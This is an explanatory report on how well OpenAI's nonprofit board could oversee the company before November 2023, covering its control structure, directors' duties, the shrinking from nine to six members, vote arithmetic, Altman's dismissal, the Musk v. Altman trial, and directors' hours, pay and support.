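# How well the OpenAI nonprofit board could oversee the company before November 2023

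## The board's powers and duties

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), very roughly a machine that can do most of the work people do, and to have it benefit everyone, not only shareholders. Within a few years, computing cost more than donors would give. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a subsidiary that could take investors' money but left the nonprofit's board of directors in control.

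From then until November 2023, a board of fewer than ten people had final authority over a company that Microsoft was backing with billions of dollars. Some members worked at OpenAI, and the rest served part-time alongside other jobs. Their formal powers were unusually broad because they answered to no shareholders. People who were there still disagree about how well the board could use those powers.

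### How the nonprofit controlled the company

The subsidiary, OpenAI LP, was a limited partnership, in which the general partner has legal control and the limited partners hold a financial stake without running the business. OpenAI (2019) explained at the launch that the nonprofit was the general partner and that investors and employees were limited partners. The limited partners all signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of mission, came before their own returns.

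OpenAI also limited those returns, which is why it called the subsidiary a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

By 2023 the chain of companies had grown longer. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes the structure, with the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., and its board at the top. The nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit business. Financial stakes were arranged separately from control. A holding company pooled the stakes of the nonprofit, the employees and the investors, and it owned most of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company. Microsoft held a minority economic interest in OpenAI Global.

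The two routes were kept separate so that a claim on profits carried no vote. Microsoft is the clearest case. It had no seat on the board despite being the largest investor, and it learned of Altman's dismissal about a minute before the public did (Fan and Nguyen, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, 2025).

The board could appoint or dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's consent. It also chose its own members. According to *Non-profit motives*, an article from the week after the chief executive's dismissal, a majority of directors could add or remove a colleague. The bylaws, which date from January 2016, let that majority act by written consent, without a formal meeting or warning, so four signatures were enough on a board of six. Because the board chose its own members, investors could not pack it, but no outsider would fill an empty seat either, and by the autumn of 2023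 several seats were empty.

The board also had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, which OpenAI defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft, the company's main investor, had licences and commercial terms that covered only technology short of AGI, so such a finding would have left it with no rights under those terms to the most valuable system OpenAI had ever built. To decide sensibly, directors would have needed detailed, current knowledge of what the company's models could do, and the company's own staff were best placed to provide it.

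OpenAI also published rules about who could sit on the board. In 2019 it said that only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at any time. Directors with stakes could not vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, for example on payouts. This rule works only if the directors know who holds which stakes. A later version of the policy, which Fan and Nguyen quote from OpenAI's website, said that the board "remains majority independent" and that independent directors hold no equity in OpenAI.

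OpenAI used "independent" to describe a director without equity, which is different from an outside director, someone who does not work for the company. In March 2019 the board had three inside directors, who did work for the company: Altman, by then chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chairman and chief technology officer; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. It had five outside directors: Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Tasha McCauley. Hoffman's charitable foundation was also one of the first investors.

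By November 2023 the board consisted of the same three insiders and three outside directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Helen Toner. OpenAI could therefore meet its own rule requiring an independent majority only by counting an insider as independent. That insider was presumably Altman, who held no equity directly and had only a small indirect interest through an investment fund. The rule addressed directors' financial conflicts of interest, but it still allowed the chief executive to vote on the board that supervised him, alongside two directors who worked for him.

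OpenAI has since replaced most of this structure. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the one announced in October 2025, in which the business is a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no profit cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the corporation and appoints the corporation's directors. The Foundation's board has eleven members, and Altman is the only one who works for the company. He and D'Angelo are the only members left from the board of November 2023.

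### Legal duties and board capacity

Lawyers usually divide the duties that directors owe an American nonprofit into three. The duty of care requires directors to pay attention and to become reasonably informed before deciding. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the organisation's interests ahead of their own and to disclose conflicts. The duty of obedience requires them to keep the organisation to its stated purpose, though some courts treat this as part of the duty of loyalty.

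OpenAI's policy required each director to perform these duties to further its mission, "safe AGI that is broadly beneficial", and stated that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors. Confino (2023), writing during the crisis, concluded that the board answered to no shareholders and owed its duty to all of mankind. But humanity had no way to call a meeting or vote out a director, and *Non-profit motives* describes the board as answerable only to itself.

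State attorneys general can take a charity's leaders to court for straying from its purpose. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, counted this among the main safeguards of the old arrangement. An attorney general can act on a breach after the fact but does not read board papers or question upcoming product releases, so only the directors could oversee the company day to day.

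The directors depended on other people for most of what they knew. The law generally allows directors to rely in good faith on what a company's officers tell them, because otherwise nobody could sit on a board part-time. But unless a board has its own way to find things out, its judgement can be only about as good as the officers' candour.

Board capacity means the filled seats, time, experience and information a board has for oversight, along with the means to check that information and act on it. Each filled seat adds a vote and a person to share the work. Outside directors with careers elsewhere were bound to have little time (D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Toner worked at a Georgetown University research centre). Experience can include knowing the technology, having run a large company, or having sat on a board when something went wrong, and not even the founders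 had all of it. Fan and Nguyen recall that when Altman was asked in 2015 about his experience with nonprofits, he answered that he had "very little".

Oversight depends on what directors hear about products, safety tests and money, and how soon they hear it. Directors also need ways to check that information, such as a lawyer who works for the board rather than management, direct access to employees, and the option of hiring an outside investigator. Finally, they need to be able to act on it. OpenAI's board had the legal power to act, but a decision also has to survive the reaction of the people it affects.

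Oversight depends on the combination of a board's size, its information and its directors' time. An extra director helps little if everyone reads the same slides from management, and a well-informed director with little time may never ask difficult questions. When a board turns out not to have known something important, there are at least two possible explanations. The directors may not have asked, which reflects on their care, or they may have asked and received a false or partial answer, which reflects on the officer who gave it. Much of the argument about OpenAI's board is about which of these happened on each occasion.

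### The removal of Sam Altman and *Musk v. Altman*

On Friday 17 November 2023 Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered its ability to exercise its responsibilities. It also removed Brockman as chairman. He had not been at the meeting, and he resigned from the company the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, but two days later the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch. Investors pressed for Altman's return. By Fan and Nguyen's account, nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter on 20 November threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. The count later reached about 745 of 770.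 Sutskever also signed, and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who kept a seat. The new board also included Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

The directors blamed what Altman had told them or had not told them. Employees wrote in their letter that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". Fan and Nguyen put more weight on the governance design. They argue that the board had no strong way to check a dominant chief executive, and that investors and staff could force it to back down when it tried. These explanations concern different parts of the board's capacity for oversight, and all could be partly true.

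A court later heard much evidence on this in a case about something else. Musk, who had left the board in February 2018, sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that suit, and filed again in federal court in August. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, two claims against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI reached trial, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk said that he had given about $38 million on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and that the defendants had turned it into a business and profited unfairly from the change. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed a claim of breach of fiduciary duty in 2025, and Musk dropped his fraud claims days before the trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. OpenAI argued that Musk had quit when he did not get his way, and had never delivered the $1 billion he promised.

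On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations, which sets the deadline for filing a lawsuit (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. The claim that Microsoft had aided the breach of trust failed along with the main one (Local News Matters, 2026).

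OpenAI won on timing, and the jurors did not rule on the substance of the case. According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that they answered only the timing questions and never reached the question of whether anyone had broken a trust. Nobody had asked them to decide whether Altman misled his board in 2023, so people on either side who cite the verdict as settling that are mistaken.

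The next day Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California. Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers had suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which he should have sued is a question of fact and she saw substantial evidence for the jury's answer. Even if Musk won, he would revive a donor's complaint about OpenAI's turn towards profit, as the case never included the directors' complaint about candour.

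### How much weight the evidence can bear

Former executives and directors testified under oath for the trial, some in the courtroom and some in recorded depositions. Their testimony deserves more trust than an interview or a podcast because witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution, and the other side's lawyers can question their accounts. It is less reliable on other people's motives and the exact order of events several years earlier than on what the witnesses personally saw or said.

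Nearly all of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in the dispute. Musk owns a rival AI company, xAI. Altman was defending his job and his reputation, and Fortune observed that the verdict could clear the way for OpenAI to sell shares to the public. The directors who dismissed Altman have to justify a decision that led to most of them losing their seats. Musk's lawyers used the dismissal to argue that even OpenAI's board had not trusted Altman. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, OpenAI's lawyer replied in closing arguments that documents and every other important witness supported Altman's account, and that nothing supported Musk's. The jury did not have to decide which man to believe.

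Documents from the time are often better evidence than either man's memory, because the people writing them did not yet know what the quarrel would be about. They include emails, text messages and the nonprofit's Form 990, the annual public tax return on which a US charity lists its directors, their weekly hours and their pay. However, lawyers pick the exhibits that help their client, and the hours on a tax return are an estimate. OpenAI's web pages are much more reliable evidence of what the company promised than of what it did.

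Some of the most detailed accounts of the events of 2023 come from journalists who relied on anonymous sources. Readers cannot tell what these sources stood to gain, so the accounts are more credible where the reporter saw the underlying document or someone later confirmed the story under oath.

Murati told the court that Altman had sown distrust among top executives and had been deceptive with senior leaders. Her testimony is especially persuasive because, by her own account, she had wanted him to stay on as chief executive.

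## How the board shrank from nine directors to six

OpenAI's board was at its largest when ChatGPT made the company famous. OpenAI's 2022 Form 990, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, lists nine voting members at the end of that year, a month after the release of ChatGPT. Three of them worked for the company. By June 2023, three of the six outside directors had left, and their seats were still empty when the board dismissed Altman in November. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* called six an unusually small number for a company reportedly worth $80 billion.

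The three directors who left each had a plausible reason, but their departures changed who could win a vote and left the remaining directors unable to agree on new members.

### Membership from 2015 to November 2023

The table below draws on the names in each year's Form 990, collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, and on OpenAI's announcements. *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which Loeber compiled the day after Altman's dismissal, fills some of the gaps using archived copies of OpenAI's website and directors' LinkedIn profiles.

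| When | Directors | Number | Where the sources conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Altman, Musk | 2 | |
| End of 2016 | Altman, Musk, Chris Clark | 3 | Some lists add Jonathan Levy, who was secretary and treasurer |
| End of 2017 | Altman, Musk, Clark, Brockman, Karnofsky, perhaps Sutskever | 5 or 6 | "Research Dir." beside Sutskever's name may be only his job title |
| End of 2018 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Karnofsky, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sue Yoon, perhaps Hoffman | 7 or 8 | Hoffman's LinkedIn profile has him joining in March 2018, but he is not on that year's tax return |
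| End of 2019 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Karnofsky, D'Angelo, McCauley, Hoffman, perhaps Zilis | 7 or 8 | OpenAI's March 2019 announcement includes Zilis, but the tax return has Yoon instead |
| End of 2020 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Karnofsky, D'Angelo, McCauley, Hoffman, Zilis | 8 | |
| End of 2021 and of 2022 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Hoffman, Zilis, Will Hurd, Toner | 9 | Karnofsky left in autumn 2021, on an uncertain date |
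| June to 17 November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | 6 | The 2023 exits have several dates |

Karnofsky joined the board in 2017, when Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he founded, gave OpenAI $30 million. He left because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic, a rival.

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 lists Hoffman's term as ending on 6 February, Zilis's on 25 February and Hurd's on 31 May. Hoffman's LinkedIn profile gives January, and he told the public only in March. Press reports put Zilis's exit in March and Hurd's in July, most likely because journalists used the dates when the departures became news rather than when the terms ended. The return's dates are probably the best available, since Altman signed it under penalty of perjury, but they are not perfect. It lists Altman as a director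 until 19 November, two days after the board announced that it had removed him.

### Why Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd left

Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, said that he was leaving to avoid conflicts of interest. Malay Mail (2023) reported that his venture capital firm, Greylock, was funding Tome, which generates presentations, and other companies that paid to use OpenAI's tools. He had also co-founded Inflection AI, a startup working on technology similar to OpenAI's. Hoffman wrote that OpenAI's board had always been careful about conflicts, but that he had begun to wonder whether his seat might "look like it's leading to differential economic advancement" (quoted in NECN).

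Two days after Altman's dismissal, Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023) gave a different account, in which Altman had asked Hoffman to leave and had been adamant about it. The sources were anonymous and spoke during a fight over Altman's conduct. Still, both accounts can be true, because Hoffman's conflicts of interest were real whoever raised them first.

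Hoffman had an alternative to resigning. OpenAI's original bylaws let the nonprofit do business with a director's company if the directors without a stake knew the facts and approved the deal. That procedure works well enough when the company is a customer or supplier, but not when it is a competitor, because a director who sits on both boards hears both companies' plans. Yet D'Angelo kept his seat while Quora built Poe, a chatbot platform that relied partly on OpenAI's models and partly competed with them. Loeber thought D'Angelo's conflict was more direct than Hoffman's. If Semafor's sources were right, Altman, whom the board supervised, had pressed Hoffman to leave over a problem that D'Angelo arguably shared. Altman could not remove a director on his own authority, but Hoffman's agreement to resign made a board vote unnecessary.

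Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, left within weeks. Loeber found no public explanation. Most guesses concern her ties to Musk, who by then was attacking OpenAI in public.

Hurd left the board to run for president. OpenAI (2021) had appointed him, a former Republican congressman from Texas, for his expertise in public policy. He announced his candidacy on 22 June 2023, as Weissert (2023) reported in *Former CIA officer Will Hurd launches Republican presidential campaign*. American charities may not take part in election campaigns, and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation repeats the ban. The ban does not cover directors' private activities, so the law probably did not oblige Hurd to resign, but having a presidential candidate on the board would have been awkward.

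Hurd's campaign ended in October, barely three months after it began, according to WHYY. He was then available again, but the board did not bring him back. In November, the employees who wanted Altman reinstated asked for two new lead independent directors and, as Fan and Nguyen note, suggested Hurd as one of them.

The other name in the employees' letter was Bret Taylor, whom the board had already considered and not appointed.

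### How the departures changed the votes

The oldest surviving rules for the board's votes are the bylaws of January 2016, which OpenAI attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) with California's registry of charities. They cannot be exactly the rules of 2023, because they allowed at most seven directors and OpenAI reported eight in 2020. The directors had presumably raised the limit and may have changed other rules too. OpenAI's 2023 tax return describes the basic arrangement in the same terms, so that part had survived.

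As the board, the directors ran the organisation and chose its officers, including the chief executive. They were also, legally, the nonprofit's only "members", roughly the equivalent of shareholders, and in that role they elected and removed directors. Each director had one vote in either role, and the bylaws gave nobody a tie-breaking vote.

A board meeting needed a majority of the directors in office to attend, and a majority of those present could then decide. Any two directors could call a meeting at 48 hours' notice. The board could also act in writing, but only if every director agreed.

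The directors could act more easily as members, because a majority could elect or remove a director, with or without cause, just by signing.

The next table applies these rules to 2023, using the dates on the tax return. It assumes that everyone votes.

| Period | Inside and outside directors | Votes needed | Could the outsiders win alone? | Outside votes the insiders needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
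| Until 6 February | 3 and 6 | 5 of 9 | Yes, with one to spare | 2 |
| 6 to 25 February | 3 and 5 | 5 of 8 | Yes, if all agreed | 2 |
| 25 February to 31 May | 3 and 4 | 4 of 7 | Yes, if all agreed | 1 |
| From 31 May | 3 and 3 | 4 of 6 | No | 1 |

At the start of the year, the board's six outsiders could overrule its three insiders even if one outsider disagreed. After Hoffman and Zilis left, the outsiders still had a four-to-three majority, but they could overrule the insiders only if they all agreed. They lost their majority when Hurd resigned, although his departure was the least controversial of the three.

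From then on, the three outside directors could not hold a valid meeting by themselves, because a quorum required four. If one insider attended, the outside directors could pass a motion with three of the four votes. But insiders who expected a hostile motion could all attend and force a tie, or all stay away and prevent a quorum.

The insiders now needed only one outside director's support to win a vote, instead of two. This made each outside director more important to Altman and more exposed.

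Insiders and outsiders did not always vote as blocs. Sutskever worked for Altman but joined the three outsiders in voting to dismiss him. They could not have dismissed Altman without Sutskever's vote, which was the fourth.

The members' powers also help explain how four people could dismiss a chief executive who had a vote himself. The board could not dismiss Altman in writing if he objected, because written board decisions had to be unanimous. But under the 2016 rules, four members could first sign a paper removing Altman and Brockman as directors. The remaining four would then be the whole board and could dismiss Altman as chief executive by a unanimous vote.

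### Why the seats stayed empty

OpenAI had filled earlier vacancies quickly. When Musk left on 20 or 21 February 2018, the company said it planned to add another director soon. D'Angelo joined about two months later, on 24 April, and Hoffman may have joined in March. Yoon and McCauley were also on the board by the end of the year. In 2021, Toner joined on 8 September, and OpenAI didn't remove Karnofsky's name from its website until October or November, so the seat may never have been empty. But in 2023, OpenAI appointed no directors in the more than nine months between Hoffman's exit and Altman's dismissal.

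The bylaws put no pressure on the directors to hurry. The members "may" fill a vacancy, and the text sets no deadline.

Disagreement seems to have been the main obstacle to filling the vacancies. Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported in The New York Times' *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (2023) that the directors had argued for months about whom to appoint. They also reported that Altman and the board had been bickering for more than a year. At least some of that bickering was about other things, because it must have started before Hoffman's seat fell empty in February.

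McCauley later testified in a deposition that she had been concerned about Taylor's deference to Altman when Taylor was an earlier candidate for the board. On paper Taylor was a strong candidate. He had been co-chief executive of Salesforce and chairman of Twitter, and several of the sitting directors had never run anything of that size. During the November crisis, Altman texted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to propose a new board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. That gives some support to McCauley's concern, though a chief executive can reasonably want an experienced director without expecting obedience.

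The board was divided between three insiders, including Altman, and three outside directors. A seventh director who usually sided with one group would have given it four votes out of seven. With that majority, the outside directors could have acted without any insider's support, including against Altman, the chief executive. Electing a director took four of the six votes, so each group could block the other's candidates and had good reason to do so.

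That explains the deadlock after May, but not the earlier months. Until Hurd left, the outside directors had a majority and could have elected someone even if Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all objected, so resistance from the insiders cannot be the whole explanation. The outsiders may have disagreed among themselves. They may also have wanted a candidate everyone could accept, as boards usually do, particularly if they did not yet expect to need the votes. In March they had no obvious reason to think Hurd would be gone by June.

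A reader who replied to Loeber's timeline cited press reports and attributed the lack of new directors to a stalemate. That is probably right for the summer and autumn, but in the spring the outside directors still had a chance to restore a comfortable majority and did not take it.

### The dispute over Toner's research paper

In October 2023, while the board was still evenly split, Toner and several co-authors published an academic paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. They praised Anthropic for delaying its chatbot, Claude, and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". Altman confronted Toner and, according to Metz and colleagues, called the paper a danger to the company.

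One of Altman's concerns was that the paper came out while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI. A person familiar with the dispute told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that Altman feared regulators would take criticism from a director as a sign of deeper trouble. This was a reasonable worry for a chief executive. But Toner studied AI policy for a living, and OpenAI had put her on a board whose duty was to the mission. A rule against praising a competitor's caution is hard to reconcile with that duty. After Altman complained, she emailed the other directors about the paper and offered to answer their questions.

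Altman then spoke to some of the directors himself. Multiple people told BNN Bloomberg that he misrepresented directors' views to one another and suggested that the others agreed Toner should resign. In a May 2024 interview, Toner said that Altman "started lying to other board members", according to *Openai helen toner explains why sam altman was fired*.

*OpenAI Leaks Confirm the Story*, a commentary on later press coverage, cites stories in The New York Times, Time, The Washington Post and Business Insider as confirmation that Altman tried to remove Toner through deception. These stories don't amount to four independent confirmations, because only a handful of people took part in the conversations and the same people may have spoken to several reporters. Toner is also hardly a neutral witness to an attempt to take her seat.

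Altman has attributed complaints of this kind to having been too conflict-averse. That could explain them without a deliberate lie, since a chief executive who sounds out directors one at a time and is agreeable to each can easily leave them with different ideas of what the others think. It is harder to explain the specific allegation this way, because telling one director that a second wants a third to resign is a statement of fact. The directors could check it by talking to each other, without documents, lawyers or technical expertise, so it was much easier to test than most of what Altman told them.

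Altman might have tried persuasion because Toner could resign without a board vote. Removing her took four votes out of six, and the 2016 bylaws did not stop her from voting on her own seat. Even with Brockman's and Sutskever's votes, Altman would have needed D'Angelo's or McCauley's.

Helen Toner's resignation would have left five directors, three of them insiders. If the insiders voted together, they could have filled every empty seat with people of their choosing and ended the deadlock on Altman's terms. There is no evidence that Altman planned this, and his anger about her paper is enough to explain his behaviour. But the other outside directors had good reason to see an attempt to remove her as a threat to them too.

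Toner's departure would not necessarily have saved Altman's job. D'Angelo, McCauley and Sutskever would still have had three of the five votes, though they would have needed Sutskever for a majority, just as they did with Toner on the board.

### Would a larger board have kept Altman?

The day after the dismissal, Loeber argued that it had become more likely because the board had shrunk. He wrote that the board would probably not have acted as it did if Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd "or even just one of them" had stayed.

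D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner and Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, and their four votes were a majority of the six-member board. Four votes would also have been a majority of seven if one of the three departed directors had stayed. If two or three had stayed, the board would have had eight or nine members and needed five votes. The departures therefore decided the outcome only if at least two of these directors would otherwise have stayed and none of them would have joined the four.

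Hoffman would probably have been hard to convince. He was an investor in OpenAI and a director of Microsoft, and he later told journalists that after the dismissal he had looked for embezzlement or sexual harassment and found nothing. But as an OpenAI director he would have seen the evidence that Sutskever gave his colleagues, and he might have thought differently. Zilis was close to Musk, who was not an ally of Altman's by then. Altman's supporters among the staff wanted Hurd on the board, which suggests that they trusted him to be fair to Altman but is little guide to how he would have voted after seeing the same evidence. A larger board would have needed one of these three to vote for dismissal, and it could have gone either way.

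Extra directors could also have changed the deliberations before the vote. The four had to keep their talks secret from Altman for weeks, which would have been harder with more people involved. Hoffman might have asked how investors and employees would react. A larger board might therefore have chosen a warning, a formal investigation or a slower handover.

A larger board could equally have acted sooner. With six outside directors, five of them could have removed Altman without relying on Sutskever, who regretted his vote within days. Six would also have had more time between them, since the tax returns list each outside director as working three hours a week. The empty seats made the board worse at supervising Altman, but they also left fewer people who could block his dismissal once Sutskever turned against him.

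As the board shrank, each remaining director's outside connections also mattered more. Loeber objected that Toner and McCauley both sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation founded in Britain that he called highly ideological, and he expected them to vote alike. One of his readers disputed that description of the organisation. Two directors with similar views held two of nine votes in January and two of six by June.

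Nine is not necessarily the right number of directors. On a small board, everyone has to take part, and directors can less easily assume that someone else has read the documents. Meetings are easier to arrange, and directors can quickly compare what the chief executive has told each of them. Such comparisons mattered in the dispute over Toner's seat. After the crisis, OpenAI's board became even smaller, and according to OpenAI it had three voting members at the end of 2023: Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo.

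None of those three worked for the company, however, and three people cannot tie if they all vote. The board of six could tie, and half its members were the chief executive and two people who worked under him. One more outside director would have removed both problems. OpenAI rebuilt the board in 2024, and ProPublica lists nine current directors on that year's return, the same number as before Hoffman left. This time Altman was the only one on the company's staff.

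## Directors' time, pay, support and experience

OpenAI's tax returns list most of its outside directors as working exactly three hours a week. Between 2019 and 2023, the company they oversaw grew from about 100 people to about 700, while the nonprofit shrank to two employees. The reported hours don't reliably show how hard the directors worked, but the returns also show what they earned and how little help they had.

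### Hours on the tax returns

Form 990 reports each director's average weekly hours separately for the charity and any related organisations. OpenAI's return for 2020 lists three hours a week for D'Angelo, Hoffman, Karnofsky and McCauley, and ten for Zilis, the fifth outside director. It lists Altman, Brockman and Sutskever at ten hours each for the nonprofit and 30 each for the company.

On its return for 2022, OpenAI reported three hours a week for each of the six outside directors, including Zilis. It reported another three for McCauley at a related organisation, without explaining what she did there. It now listed the insiders at five hours for the nonprofit and 35 for the company. For 2023, OpenAI reported the same split for the insiders and again listed three hours for every outside director.

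The reported hours look like stock figures. The 2023 return gives the same hours for D'Angelo, who served all year, as for Hoffman, who left in early February, and Taylor and Summers, who joined on 29 November, which is hard to believe. The insiders' hours always add up to 40, though Altman probably did not work exactly 40 hours a week. OpenAI also signed the 2020 and 2023 returns more than ten months after the year ended, so anyone estimating a director's January hours at that point was looking back almost two years.

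Even an accurate weekly average would not show when directors did the work. A director who averaged three hours a week could spread the year's 156 hours evenly or save them for an emergency. The form also does not separate time in board meetings from time spent reading safety reports or phoning employees, although a director may learn very different things from each. The figures are best read as a rough sign that OpenAI expected a small part-time commitment.

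### Which directors OpenAI paid

Most outside directors were unpaid, but Zilis and Hurd were paid. The table uses ProPublica's data and shows combined pay in US dollars from the nonprofit and related organisations, excluding benefits. A dash means the year's return does not list the person.

| Director | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'Angelo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
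| McCauley | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hoffman | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Karnofsky | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Yoon | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| Zilis | – | 200,000 | 100,000 | 75,000 | 0 |
| Hurd | – | – | 67,433 | 75,000 | 0 |
| Toner | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altman | 24,143 | 55,108 | 58,333 | 62,400 | 64,957 |
| Brockman | 41,692 | 55,108 | 57,442 | 95,659 | 65,000 |
| Sutskever | 263,441 | 298,372 | 278,609 | 312,849 | 300,000 |

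Zilis received $375,000 over three years. The nonprofit paid the first $200,000, probably for more than sitting on the board, since she also worked more than three times as many hours as the other outside directors. OpenAI counted only four of its eight voting members as independent that year, although five worked elsewhere. The tax form defines independence by pay and business dealings. A director can take reasonable fees for board service and still count as independent, but not if they receive an employee's salary or a large consulting fee.

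By 2022 OpenAI counted all six outside directors as independent, including Zilis and Hurd, who were paid $75,000 each, so those payments look like ordinary directors' fees. Hurd's 2021 pay fits the same pattern. He joined in early May and received $67,433, which is about eight months' pay at the $100,000 Zilis received that year.

From 2021 the fees came from a related organisation, not from the nonprofit. Directors are usually paid by the business they oversee, and the fees can make them a little less willing to oppose its management. Fees also give a board a reason to ask directors for more of their time. Neither effect applied to the outside directors when they dismissed Altman in November 2023, because D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had no reported pay in any year.

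By contrast, OpenAI paid all eight outside directors on its next board in 2024, and six of them received at least $127,500.

The pay figures have a large gap because the 2023 return leaves out equity-based pay, as Fortune (2024) noted. OpenAI disclosed in the return that three of its listed directors and officers took part in a "profits interests" scheme, which gives rights to a share of future gains. It did not name the three, and it valued the interests at zero on the day it granted them. An inside director's reported salary is therefore a poor guide to what he stood to gain from the company's growth. The outside directors' reported pay of zero is probably closer to the truth, because OpenAI's policy was that its independent directors held no equity.

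### The outside directors' main jobs

In 2022 and 2023 D'Angelo was running Quora, and Loeber thought its chatbot platform, Poe, was taking up all of D'Angelo's time. Hoffman had work at Greylock and Inflection and a seat on Microsoft's board, and Zilis had work at Neuralink.

Toner was director of strategy and foundational research grants at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, according to LittleSis' *Mira Murati*, a database page on people connected with OpenAI. McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. Hurd had left Congress in 2021 and turned to his presidential campaign in 2023.

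Company directors commonly have other demanding jobs, and some of the jobs OpenAI's directors held were useful to it. D'Angelo was building a product on OpenAI's models, so he knew what that was like. Toner's job required her to follow AI policy closely. But busy directors need help preparing questions and following up on the answers, and OpenAI's board had very little such help.

### Meetings and committees

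The tax returns do not show how often the board met, only whether OpenAI kept records of its meetings and written decisions, which it said it did for 2020 and 2023. Three hours a week could therefore have meant a long meeting every month, or four meetings a year with a lot of reading in between.

The board had committees at times. OpenAI's *Supplemental Information to Form 990 or 990-EZ* for 2018 mentions a board finance committee that approved the tax return. By 2020 the chief operating officer was presenting the return to the board instead. For 2021, OpenAI reported that its secretary would present it to the board "or their designee", which may have meant a single person.

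In 2020 and 2021, a committee of disinterested directors set executives' pay based on pay for comparable jobs. It had less to do than most pay committees, since Altman's reported salary was under $60,000. For 2020, OpenAI answered no when asked whether committees with authority to act for the board had documented their work. That could mean the pay committee kept no minutes, or that it could only make recommendations.

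The 2023 return describes an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors. OpenAI filed that return in November 2024, a year after Altman's dismissal, and the passage explains how directors reviewed the return itself. It is therefore good evidence about the new board, but not about whether the old board had an audit committee.

Board committees usually cover finance, pay and audit. None of the committees named in these returns was responsible for following AI safety. Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law should require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. On a board like OpenAI's, such a committee could have given two or three directors a standing reason to ask for test results before each release. But it would not have given them more time, and its members would have made up a third or half of the six-person board.

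### Staff and lawyers

The nonprofit had 11 employees in 2020 and two in both 2022 and 2023. In 2023 it reported paying only two people from its own accounts: Chris Clark, the secretary and treasurer, and Emmett Shear, who was chief executive for ten days in November. If those were the two employees, Clark was the nonprofit's only employee for most of the year.

Clark, who had been OpenAI's first chief operating officer, worked mainly for the company. The 2023 return lists ten hours a week for the nonprofit and 30 for related organisations, which paid $325,000 of his $375,000 salary. As secretary, he reminded directors and officers of the conflict-of-interest policy once a year and answered their questions about it. This was how OpenAI said it monitored and enforced the policy. A yearly reminder helps people who want to disclose an interest but is unlikely to uncover one that somebody has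 left out.

In 2020 the nonprofit's lawyer, general counsel David Lansky, also divided his time, working ten hours a week for the nonprofit and 30 for the company, which provided all of his pay. Sharing a lawyer saves money and works well while the two organisations have the same goals. But it becomes a problem when directors want confidential advice about the chief executive, because the lawyer also has to work with him every day.

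Boards can hire outside lawyers, but the nonprofit probably wasn't paying a law firm to advise its directors regularly in 2023. It spent only $7,685 on legal fees that year, down from $77,913 in 2020, while spending $152,290 on accountants. The directors took legal advice before announcing Altman's dismissal, and $7,685 would have bought very little of it. Somebody else probably paid, most likely the company, so the low figure doesn't prove that the board lacked legal help that autumn.

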